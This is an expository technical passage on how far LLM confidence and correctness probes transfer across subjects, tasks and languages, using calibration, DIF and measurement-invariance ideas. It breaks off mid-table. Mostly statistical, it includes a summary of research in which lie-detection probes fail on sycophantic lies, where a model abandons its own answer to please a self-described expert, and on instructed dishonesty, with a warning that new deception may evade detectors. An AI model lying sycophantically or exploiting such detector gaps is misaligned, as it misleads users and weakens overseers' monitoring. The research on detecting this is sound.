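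Whether a signal can meet both requirements, equal measurement and equal calibration, depends on the choice of latent variable. If the latent variable is the chance of success, a signal that reported this chance exactly would meet both. It would give the same score at the same chance in every subject, and a score of 0.8 would always mean an 80 per cent chance. The requirements conflict in this case because of noise in the signal, so a less noisy signal reduces the conflict. If the latent variable is correctness itself, even the exact signal would fail equal measurement, because right answers would score lower on average in the harder subject.

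### Separating a changed signal from a changed base rate

A calibration gap alone doesn't show that a signal has changed its meaning. The developer can investigate by grading a sample of answers in each group and comparing the groups' score distributions, separately for right and wrong answers. If the distributions match in both comparisons, the difference in accuracy explains the gap. The two calibration curves, plotted in log-odds, should then be parallel and separated by the difference between the logits of the two accuracy rates. If the distributions don't match, either the signal or the mix of difficulty has changed. Matching cases on the model's success rate, as in the DIF analysis, can tell these apart.

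The direction of the gap also gives evidence about its cause. In the normal example, the subject with higher accuracy has the higher chance of a right answer at every score. If the model were less accurate in law but its law answers were right more often at the same score, the lower accuracy could not explain the gap, and the developer would have good reason to suspect the signal.

Research on university admissions shows that calibration alone can mislead. Studies generally find that admission tests overpredict the grades of ethnic minority students in the United States, which suggests that the scores are too generous to them. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, used data from 176 colleges and universities to examine measurement and prediction together. They estimated that Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on the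 SAT mathematics test than white students with the same underlying ability, which would mean that the scores were too low. After they allowed for measurement error in the test, nearly a quarter of the significant differences in prediction intercepts were no longer significant.

*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026) estimates how much base rates explain differences between emotion classifiers. Öhman and Koufakou trained a model to label emotions in text, with a separate output for each of three training datasets. On the same 2,765 texts, one output flagged 70.8 per cent as fearful and another flagged 7.6 per cent, although they ranked the texts similarly (correlation 0.897). Over 30 comparisons between outputs, the average difference in probability was 0.193. Shifting the log-odds by the difference in training base rates halved it to 0.096, and fitting the best possible shift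 reduced it to 0.076. A shift can't change how an output ranks texts, so it couldn't reconcile two of the outputs for surprise, whose rankings had a correlation of only 0.329. The study is only an analogy for probes, because it doesn't fit latent variables and it compares classifiers with each other rather than one signal across groups.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a case closer to that of a frozen probe. The predictor reads the early steps of a coding agent's work and stops the run once it is at least 95 per cent confident of success or failure. Cao trained it on runs from nine models and applied it to a tenth, holding out each of the ten models in turn. For predictions of failure, average confidence exceeded the share of correct predictions by 0.106, and correcting for each new model's true success rate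 cut this gap to 0.042. For predictions of success, the correction only reduced the gap from 0.019 to 0.017. GPT-5 mini had a much larger gap on predicted successes, 0.186 before the correction and 0.142 after it. Differences in success rate can't explain a remaining gap that large, so a developer would have to look for a change in how the predictor responds to that model.

### Thresholds in HalluScan

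In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six hallucination detection methods on answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models hallucinated in 93 per cent of their answers to TruthfulQA, 74 per cent on Natural Questions (factual questions from Google searches) and 2.5 per cent on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science). Cherif chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on one dataset and applied it to the others. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations) and recall (the share of hallucinations that are flagged). The table gives the average over the six methods. Its last row, which is not from Cherif's study, gives the F1 of flagging every answer.

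| Threshold chosen on | ARC-Challenge | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| No threshold: flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Cherif concludes that class frequency dominates the transfer results, and the last row supports this. If a share p of the answers are hallucinations, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which matches or beats the transferred thresholds on the two datasets where hallucinations are common. The F1 scores of 0.85 on TruthfulQA and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge therefore don't show whether a threshold has kept its meaning. The detectors' average AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate in this way, was highest on ARC-Challenge (0.660, against 0.600 on TruthfulQA and 0.545 on Natural Questions).

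These results can't establish that the signals measured the same thing on all three datasets. That would require comparing the scores of hallucinated answers across datasets, and only five of the 200 ARC-Challenge answers were hallucinated.

### Correcting for a changed accuracy rate

If only the accuracy rate has changed, the developer can correct each confidence score by adding a constant to its log-odds:

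new log-odds = old log-odds + logit(new accuracy) − logit(old accuracy)

In the normal example, a confidence of 0.80 in history is corrected to 0.30 in law. The correction assumes that the old confidence was calibrated and that right answers and wrong answers each keep the same distribution of scores. Machine learning researchers call this second assumption label shift. Under it, the developer has to estimate only one number for the new subject, the model's accuracy. Grading 100 randomly chosen law answers would give that accuracy to within about 9 percentage points.

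Some methods estimate the new accuracy without grading any new answers. One, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses the share of answers on which the signal fires:

accuracy = (share that fires − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that score above the threshold. In the normal example, 36.3 per cent of law answers score above 0, and (0.363 − 0.159)/(0.841 − 0.159) gives the true accuracy of 0.30. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compares this calculation, the Rogan–Gladen method, with continuous calibration, which maps each score to an expected outcome, for language models that grade other models' answers. Continuous calibration gave confidence intervals about nine times narrower. But of the two, only the Rogan–Gladen method still worked when the calibration data had a different balance of classes from the test data.

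Without grades, however, the developer cannot tell a change in the signal from a change in accuracy. Suppose the model is also 80 per cent accurate in law, but the probe scores every law answer 0.5 lower than it would in history. The formula then puts accuracy at 60 per cent, and the correction lowers the log-odds by 1.0 when it should raise them by 1.0. The formula also fails when difficulty changes the sensitivity. In the example with easy and hard questions, it gives law an accuracy of −29 per cent. The developer would notice that a negative accuracy is impossible, but could miss the error at 60 per cent because that figure is plausible.

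A method by Saerens and colleagues estimates the new accuracy from the confidence scores themselves. It starts from the old accuracy, corrects all the scores, takes their average as the new accuracy, and repeats until the estimate settles. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, applied a version of it to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of options. They changed the class frequencies by resampling labelled test data, so the label shift assumption held by design. The method lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two tasks on which Jev was worst calibrated before the shift. It had no significant effect on the other three tasks. Recalibrating with labelled data from before the shift reduced the error much more. Much of the error therefore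 predated the shift, and changing the assumed class frequencies could not remove it.

### Calibration within groups

With enough graded answers from every group, a developer can calibrate each group separately without assuming label shift. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) explains why calibration over all questions is too weak a guarantee. A model could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals, and the two errors could cancel out. Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so a single question can belong to the law, French and multiple-choice groups.

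This approach requires the developer to choose the groups in advance, recognise which ones a new question belongs to, and grade answers in all of them. With 50 graded answers per subject near a confidence of 0.8, the standard error of each subject's accuracy is still about 6 percentage points, and covering 30 subjects would take 1,500 graded answers. A signal that is calibrated within law may still be miscalibrated within tax law if the developer didn't include tax law as a group.

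Calibrating by group also breaks measurement invariance. *Are Factor Scores Measurement Invariant?* (Lai and Tse, 2024) demonstrates this for factor scores, the estimates of θ that software calculates after fitting a factor model. The usual method pulls each estimate towards its group's average, as Kelley's formula does. In the paper's simulation, every item was invariant, but a person with a true value of −0.5 had an expected factor score of −0.45 in one group and −0.10 in the other. Using the same mean and variance for both groups when calculating the scores removed the difference.

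A developer can therefore keep two numbers for each answer: a raw or common-scale score for DIF tests and comparisons between groups, and a group-calibrated probability for deciding which answers to release. In psychological testing, Borsboom and colleagues favour measurement invariance and are reluctant to use different cutoffs for different groups, because it seems unfair to treat two applicants with the same score differently. This objection has little force when the groups are subjects, because treating two questions differently is not unfair to the questions. It has more force when the groups are languages, because a stricter threshold for a language in which the model is less accurate would withhold more correct answers from the people who speak it.

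## Testing across subjects and kinds of task

Researchers usually test a probe on new subjects with a transfer matrix. They train one probe on each dataset in a collection, freeze it, and test it on new questions from its own dataset and on all the other datasets. Seven datasets therefore give 49 AUROCs, which measure how well each probe ranks right answers above wrong ones. The seven on the diagonal are for probes tested on their own dataset, and the other 42 show how well the probes transfer to other datasets.

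An off-diagonal figure is hard to interpret without the diagonal figure for the same test dataset. Suppose a history probe has an AUROC of 0.60 on law questions. If a probe trained on law reaches 0.90, the hidden states separate right from wrong law answers, but along a direction that the history probe does not capture. If the law probe reaches only 0.62, the history probe captures nearly all the linear information, and the transfer has succeeded despite the low AUROC.

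A transferred AUROC close to the diagonal one suggests that the score depends on the same thing in both subjects, which corresponds roughly to configural invariance. It can't show that the slopes or intercepts are equal, because either can change without altering the ranking. At a threshold of 0, the probe with normally distributed scores in the previous section released 16 per cent of wrong answers. If every score were 2 higher in a new subject, the probe would release 84 per cent of them, and its AUROC would be the same.

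These researchers could check for such changes with almost no extra work. They have already graded every test answer, so they could compare the score distributions as the previous section described, but most of the studies below don't go beyond AUROC.

### Evidence for separate directions

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, built a matrix showing how well probes transfer among seven datasets. Four contain general factual questions (two of these include a passage to read), one contains biology questions, and two contain arithmetic word problems. The main probes used the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B at the token that ends the answer. Probes transferred well among three of the factual datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but there was little transfer between the biology or mathematics datasets and the others.

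Training on more varied data did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The researchers also tried to build the seventh probe's direction as a weighted sum of the other six, using labels from the seventh dataset to choose the weights, but this also fell short. A more flexible model, which routed each answer to one of 16 small networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

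These results concern ranking, which belongs to the configural level, but Azizian and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of whether a threshold keeps its meaning. They trained probes on six datasets and aimed to accept at most 30 per cent of the wrong answers on the seventh. They compared the default threshold with two versions of conformal prediction, a method that sets the threshold from the scores of graded answers. The standard version guarantees the 30 per cent limit, on average, for new questions of the same kind, while the stricter version is designed for unseen tasks.

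| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal for new tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

With the default threshold, the probe accepted a share of wrong answers that was close to the limit on average, but in the worst fifth of cases it accepted at least 69 per cent of them. Poor ranking alone would not cause this variation, because a probe that ranked answers at random but gave similar scores in every task would accept a similar share of wrong answers in each. The level or the spread of the scores must therefore have changed between tasks. This is evidence against scalar invariance, although we can't tell from the figures whether the intercept or the slope changed. The strict threshold kept to the limit by rejecting three quarters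 of the right answers.

Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer a question and then judge whether its answer was correct. They trained probes to predict this yes-or-no verdict from the hidden state just after the answer, before the model had seen the request to check it. The two tasks were trivia and MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They used only the "neutral" MNLI cases, because the model rarely revised its answer on the rest.

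| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.986 | 0.587 |
| MNLI | 0.934 | 0.868 |

The MNLI probe worked almost as well on trivia as the trivia probe did, but the trivia probe was not far above chance on MNLI. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe relies on a general feature that trivia answers share, and that the trivia probe relies on something more specific.

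A toy hidden state of two numbers, each with noise of standard deviation 1, shows how this could happen. On MNLI, the first number averages +1 for answers the model endorses and −1 for those it rejects, and the second is unrelated to the verdict. On trivia, the first number has the same averages, but the second averages +3 for endorsed answers and −3 for rejected ones. The best probe for MNLI has weights (1, 0) and the best for trivia has weights (1, 3). The MNLI probe has an AUROC of 0.92 on both tasks. The trivia probe is almost perfect on trivia but gets 0.67 on MNLI, where most of its score is noise from the second number. A developer who tested transfer in only one direction could conclude that the two tasks share a signal or that they don't, depending on the direction.

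The probe here predicted the model's verdict on its own answer. Gemma endorsed 68 per cent of its wrong trivia answers, so an AUROC of 0.934 for predicting the verdict does not show how well the probe would catch errors. When the researchers trained probes to predict whether the model would successfully correct a wrong answer it had decided to change, transfer was close to chance in both directions (0.547 and 0.477). Like the first matrix, this one is evidence only about the configural level.

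### What cosine similarity can show

Both studies also compare the probes' weights directly. The cosine similarity of two weight vectors is

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (|w₁| |w₂|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Azizian and colleagues found that most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the pair for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, exceeded 0.7. Pairs with higher similarity tended to lose less AUROC (correlation 0.59). They also trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, and found that most pairs shared less than 15 per cent of their nonzero weights.

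"Orthogonal" overstates these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, so in thousands of dimensions they are almost exactly at right angles. Gemma's hidden states have 5,376 dimensions, which gives a cosine of about 0.014 for random directions. The cosine between the trivia and MNLI probes was only 0.132, but that is still well above the figure for random directions.

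The cosine is also the same whichever probe one starts from (0.32 in the toy example), so it can't explain why transfer from MNLI to trivia worked but transfer from trivia to MNLI did not. It ignores the length of the weight vectors and the constant b, so two probes with a cosine of 1 can still give very different scores to the same answer.

The most serious problem is that cosine similarity treats all dimensions alike, even those along which the hidden states barely vary. Suppose the hidden states have two independent dimensions, with variances of 1 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The probes' cosine similarity is −0.8, which suggests that they measure nearly opposite things. But the second dimension hardly affects either probe's score, and the correlation between the scores is 0.83.

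Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with a Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Over pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98 per cent of the variation in transferred AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

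This result is not very surprising, because the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Each probe in this study was nearly perfect on its own domain, so a probe from another domain will rank the answers well if its scores agree with that probe's scores. The measure also requires a probe trained on the new task, and anyone with enough labels to train one could compute the transferred AUROC directly. The measure is mainly useful for showing that a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence for separate directions.

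### Evidence for a shared direction

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found much better transfer with a simpler probe. They recorded the model's hidden state at the end of each question, before it began to answer. To get the probe's direction, they subtracted the average state for questions the model then got wrong from the average for those it got right. They computed this direction on TriviaQA, which covers many topics, and applied it to five other question sets. Three tested narrow factual knowledge: the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, and the winners of Olympic events. The other two were simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" and the word problems of GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC of the trivia direction.

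| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
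| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

As a baseline, the researchers trained classifiers on an embedding of the question's text, which contains nothing specific to the model that answers. The baseline did better than the trivia direction on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but it transferred badly. On the sums, its AUROC was between 0.337 and 0.528, while the trivia direction's was at least 0.782. The direction therefore depends on more than the topic and wording of trivia questions.

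On GSM8K, the trivia direction performed near chance for most models, and adding more trivia questions to the training data made no difference. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well, so the hidden states contained relevant information. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions. But the trivia direction also worked on the sums, so the division seems to be between questions the model can answer in one step and problems that take several.

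These results agree with the first matrix more closely than the papers' titles suggest. Both studies found that a signal learned on general factual questions carries over to other factual questions but fails on word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found the directions learned on the narrow datasets to be mostly at right angles. They attribute the better transfer from TriviaQA to its variety. They did not turn the scores into probabilities or choose a threshold, so their evidence for a shared direction is again configural.

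### General and specific directions in the same model

Ying and colleagues argue that a probe can fail to transfer even when a common direction exists, because a probe trained on one domain may have learned a more specific direction that works better there. In the toy example, the first number corresponds to a general direction and the second to one specific to trivia. The trivia probe gives most of its weight to the second, although the first would have worked on both tasks.

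Their study is about whether statements are true and whether a model is lying, so it applies to answer correctness only by analogy. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical conduct. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But they largely failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on this last dataset tended to rank ordinary false statements above ordinary true ones (AUROC about 0.28). A single probe trained on all of these datasets together did well on each of them.

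To separate general from specific directions, Ying and colleagues use a procedure with two main stages.

1. They train a probe on all domains together and scale its direction v to length 1. They then remove that direction from every hidden state by replacing h with h − (h·v)v, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat. This produces a series of general directions at right angles to one another.
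2. With the general directions removed, they repeat the process using one domain at a time. Whatever still separates true from false in that domain must lie in other directions.

Between the two stages, the researchers also removed directions that only some of the domains share. The first general direction classified 85 to 100 per cent of cases correctly, depending on the domain. Each direction from the second stage remained accurate in its own domain but fell close to chance in the others. Whether a probe trained on the same hidden states transfers across domains can therefore depend largely on its training data.

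This reconciles much of the earlier evidence but offers limited reassurance about new subjects, because the joint probe had training examples from every domain on which it did well. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven datasets came close to the specialised ones, and that adding up the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well. A joint probe may therefore be a combination of domain-specific directions that covers the domains in its training data. Only testing on a domain left out of training can distinguish such a combination from a direction general enough for a developer's needs, and the probes trained on six datasets did poorly on that test. Ying and colleagues themselves warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

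### Layer, difficulty and instructions

The result of a transfer test can depend on the layer the researcher picks. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to separate true from false statements. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and generalised well only from the middle layers onwards.

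An AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the factor model, the loading has changed sign, which is an extreme failure of metric invariance. The researchers found that the early layers mostly encode truth in combination with whether the sentence contains a negation. Performance on the original dataset did not reveal the problem, so a developer can't use the diagonal of the matrix to choose a layer for transfer.

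Poulis and colleagues also varied the number of steps needed to check a statement while keeping the subject the same. Each statement in one task gave the number of cities, out of two, that were in a given country. A harder task used five cities. On the five-city task, a probe trained on the two-city task had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task itself. Both tasks draw on the same knowledge about cities, so the loss comes from the extra counting or from something that goes with it, such as longer statements.

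Transfer declined similarly in arithmetic as the number of operations rose from one to three. That result is harder to interpret because even probes trained on the harder expressions separated true from false poorly. The low transfer is therefore better evidence that the hidden states contain little linear information about truth than that the direction of that information changes.

Instructions also changed the matrix. When the prompt contained only the statement, a probe trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred only weakly to simple statements about cities. When the prompt first asked for an evaluation, for example "Is the following correct?", the average AUROC for the same transfer rose to 0.96. The request may lead the model to process the two kinds of statement more similarly. A developer who tests transfer with one prompt template therefore can't assume that the result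 holds for another. Apart from the reversal in the early layers, these findings concern ranking and therefore the configural level.

### Features and labels

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines which design choices help a probe transfer. It compares 19 kinds of input on seven datasets of three types: short factual questions, yes/no questions and multiple choice. Probes that used raw hidden states or attention patterns were among the best on the dataset they were trained on. These probes lost much of this advantage on other datasets of the same type, and more when the type of task changed.

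Some compressed inputs transferred better. One of them, internal variance, has three numbers: two measures of how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the entropy of the output probabilities. It may transfer better because a probe with three weights can learn little that is peculiar to one dataset. Consistent with this, replacing the linear probe with a larger network generally made transfer worse. A developer who expects to use a probe on new tasks may therefore do better with the signal that comes second on the validation set than with the one that comes first.

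On factual questions, probes did better when their training labels came from another language model's judgements of correctness than when they came from word overlap with the reference answer. Word overlap marks a correct paraphrase as wrong, so a probe trained on it partly learns to predict phrasing. If two datasets have different kinds of labels, a probe may transfer poorly between them because of the labelling.

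Srey and colleagues then trained probes on all seven datasets and applied them to single factual claims from longer texts about people, books, landmarks and other subjects. For Qwen3-8B, the probes with compressed inputs were among the best methods on average, even compared with probes trained on 256 labelled claims from biographies. For Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, simple measures that need no training, such as entropy, were often as good or better. Some probes performed close to chance in some domains. The transfer results are AUROCs, which don't test the slopes and intercepts.

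### Correctness of code

Code allows a cleaner test, because running a program against a set of tests gives an objective label. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b write programs and then judge each one with a single yes or no. They trained probes to predict whether the program passes its tests and whether the model's verdict on it is right. The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe on the hidden state.

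| Target and model | Puzzles, own probe | Puzzles, probe from practical tasks | Practical tasks, own probe | Practical tasks, probe from puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, Qwen | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Program, gpt-oss | 0.793 | 0.690 | 0.649 | 0.575 |
| Verdict, Qwen | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.639 | 0.480 |
| Verdict, gpt-oss | 0.829 | 0.476 | 0.507 | 0.478 |

Part of the signal for program correctness carried over in both directions, but almost none of the signal for verdict correctness did, although three of the four probes had worked on their own benchmark. The hidden states, the prompt and the shift were the same for both targets, so a transfer result for one target doesn't show how well the signal for the other will transfer.

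The signal that transferred between programming languages was mostly the difficulty of the problem. A probe on Qwen's hidden state at the end of the problem description, before the model wrote any code, did as well as one that had the finished program (0.891 against 0.886, averaged over three programming languages). When Campos and colleagues moved probes from one programming language to another, their methods had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 for telling right from wrong programs written for the same problem. Such a probe can help a developer decide which problems need testing, but it is a poor way to choose between two candidate programs.

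The simplest signal, the probability that the model assigned to "yes", lost the least predictive power, and it needs no training labels. For Qwen, it predicted program correctness on the puzzles with an AUROC of 0.815, well above the probe trained on practical tasks. On programming languages the probe wasn't trained on, its average AUROC fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss, while that of the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.01 for both models. For gpt-oss, the probe lost the clear advantage it had on its training language.

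The researchers also tried to find the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. They searched for six directions along which copying values from one case into another would also transfer the verdict, and trained a probe on those six values alone. When the programming language changed, this probe predicted the correctness of Qwen's verdicts better than the ordinary probe (0.728 against 0.668), but not the correctness of gpt-oss's (0.646 against 0.668). It did not transfer reliably between benchmarks for either model. All of this evidence is about ranking. The share of programs that passed ranged from 24 to 80 per cent across the evaluation sets, which by itself would change the error rate at a fixed threshold.

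### Verbalised confidence across tasks

Stated confidence needs no training, so it can't be fitted too closely to one dataset, but its usefulness still varies from task to task. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked their six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 per cent on the same questions, with these AUROCs:

| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
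| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.694 | 0.665 | 0.913 | 0.598 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.643 | 0.637 | 0.758 | 0.531 | 0.517 | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.619 | 0.605 | 0.577 | 0.563 | 0.499 | 0.503 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.570 | 0.625 | 0.705 | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.525 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.515 | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.577 |

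No task has consistently high or low values across models. Stated confidence is most informative on sums for the two Llama models, on cities for Qwen and Mistral, on trivia for the DeepSeek model and on word problems for Ministral. It separates Llama 3.3 70B's correct sums from its incorrect ones very well, but is at or near chance on sums for three of the other five models. One model's results across tasks are therefore a poor guide to another's. The values within 0.002 of 0.5 are what one would expect from a model that states nearly the same confidence every time.

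Kumaran and colleagues recorded two signals for the same answers, which allows something closer to a metric test. The signals were Gemma's stated confidence and the log-odds it gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct, a form of P(True). The correlation between them was 0.604 on trivia and 0.090 on the neutral MNLI cases.

This correlation is the product of the two standardised loadings, and neither can exceed 1, so both must be at least 0.6 on trivia. On MNLI, at least one must be 0.3 or less, so at least one signal's loading has fallen by half or more. That signal is more likely to be stated confidence, because on MNLI it was higher on average for wrong answers that the model endorsed (0.614) than for right answers that it endorsed (0.566). On trivia, it was higher for the right answers.

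The calculation assumes that the two signals share only the latent variable. Standardised loadings also shrink when the cases are more alike, and the MNLI cases all came from one category of answer. A proper test would compare unstandardised loadings, which requires more than two signals on the same answers.

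## Testing across languages

Testers can compare confidence signals more closely across languages than across subjects, because they can ask the same question in each language. For example, they can ask for the capital of Australia in both English and Swahili. If a probe gives the Swahili answer a lower score, the topic can't be the reason.

However, translation can change a question's difficulty. A lower confidence score in Swahili may occur because the translated question is harder, because the model knows or understands less in Swahili, or because the signal is lower for Swahili text even when the model is just as likely to be right. Only the last of these violates measurement invariance.

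Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 90 of 100 attempts in English and 60 of 100 in Swahili, and the probe's average confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The probe's confidence means the same thing in both languages, whatever caused the drop in success. If it falls to 0.4, it is too low for Swahili, and if it stays at 0.9, it is too high. A tester can check the signal more broadly by comparing confidence across languages on many questions matched by success rate. A second translation can help show why the success rate fell. If the model answers that version correctly in 85 of 100 attempts, most of the drop came from the first translation.

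### Translated questions as anchors

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* measured how much questions change in difficulty between languages, using answers from 102 models on 11 language versions of MGSM and from 103 models on seven language versions of MMLU. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language. They used the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors, and tested the rest for differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English.

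| | MGSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Tested questions with DIF, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range over languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the shift in difficulty | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |
| Most DIF | Swahili and Telugu | Swahili |

If a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, a rise in difficulty of 1.14 logits cuts that chance to 24 per cent, and a rise of 1.50 cuts it to 18 per cent. Swahili stands out on MMLU, with an average shift of 2.67 logits and more than twice the DIF rate of any other language.

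These percentages leave out the anchors. On MGSM, 63 of the 250 questions were anchors, so the flagged questions make up about 36 per cent of the benchmark if no anchor has DIF. But the anchors may have DIF too, because the researchers chose them from the same responses and only for being more stable than the other questions. Finding DIF also doesn't show what caused it. A flagged question may be poorly translated, or the models may have learned the relevant fact mainly from English text.

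A developer therefore can't assume that a question and its translation are equally difficult for the model, and should measure the success rate in both languages before using translated pairs as matched cases. Purification may not help in Swahili, where most of the tested questions have DIF. Choosing anchors by subject isn't safe either. The order of difficulty changed less across languages for science questions than for other questions, but science and mathematics had the highest DIF rate on MMLU (45.1 per cent, against 23.5 per cent in the humanities).

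The choice of translator alone can change how hard a test is. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option in a list. The models answered the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. They did better on the machine translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and significantly better in 12. On the reading test Belebele, average accuracy was 98.8 per cent in English, 94.1 per cent on the human translations and 97.7 per cent on the machine translations. The models were also less overconfident on the machine translations. Du and colleagues think machine translations may stay closer to the English source, so a machine-translated test set could make a signal look more reliable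 than it would be on text that people write.

Some languages are written in two scripts, so a model can be tested on the same questions in both without translation. *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence* (Galyukshev and Alimova, 2026) used questions written by speakers of Turkic languages, some of them in two scripts with identical wording. Nine of 11 models did better on Kazakh in Cyrillic than in Latin script, with a mean gap of 7.6 percentage points. Because the wording is identical, the gap must come from how the models handle the script.

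The right answer can also differ between languages. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) includes a benchmark on which annotators from each region rate how toxic a text is. Their rating differed from the English one for 54 per cent of the aligned items. A confidence signal could appear to fail on these items only because the tester used the English answer key.

### A probe trained in French

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested whether a probe trained in one language works in others. Their probe uses every layer of the model. If h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and w_ℓ is a number learned for that layer, then

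α_ℓ = exp(w_ℓ) / Σ_k exp(w_k)

h̄ = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ h_ℓ

confidence = σ(v·h̄ + b)

The α values are positive and add up to 1, so h̄ is a weighted average of the layers. The last line is an ordinary linear probe with weights v and constant b. Training fits w, v and b together.

Kyriakou and colleagues trained their main probes only on French questions, then applied them unchanged to English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. They tested Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets. MKQA had up to 5,237 questions per language that people had originally typed into Google. Global-MMLU had 4,215 exam questions, which the models had to answer without seeing the options. People translated all of MKQA, but Google Translate produced the Polish version of Global-MMLU and part of the Russian version.

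The table shows results for Qwen at the last token of the answer. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the French probe and the second for a probe trained in the language itself.

| Language | MKQA accuracy | MKQA AUROC | MKQA ECE | Global-MMLU accuracy | Global-MMLU AUROC | Global-MMLU ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
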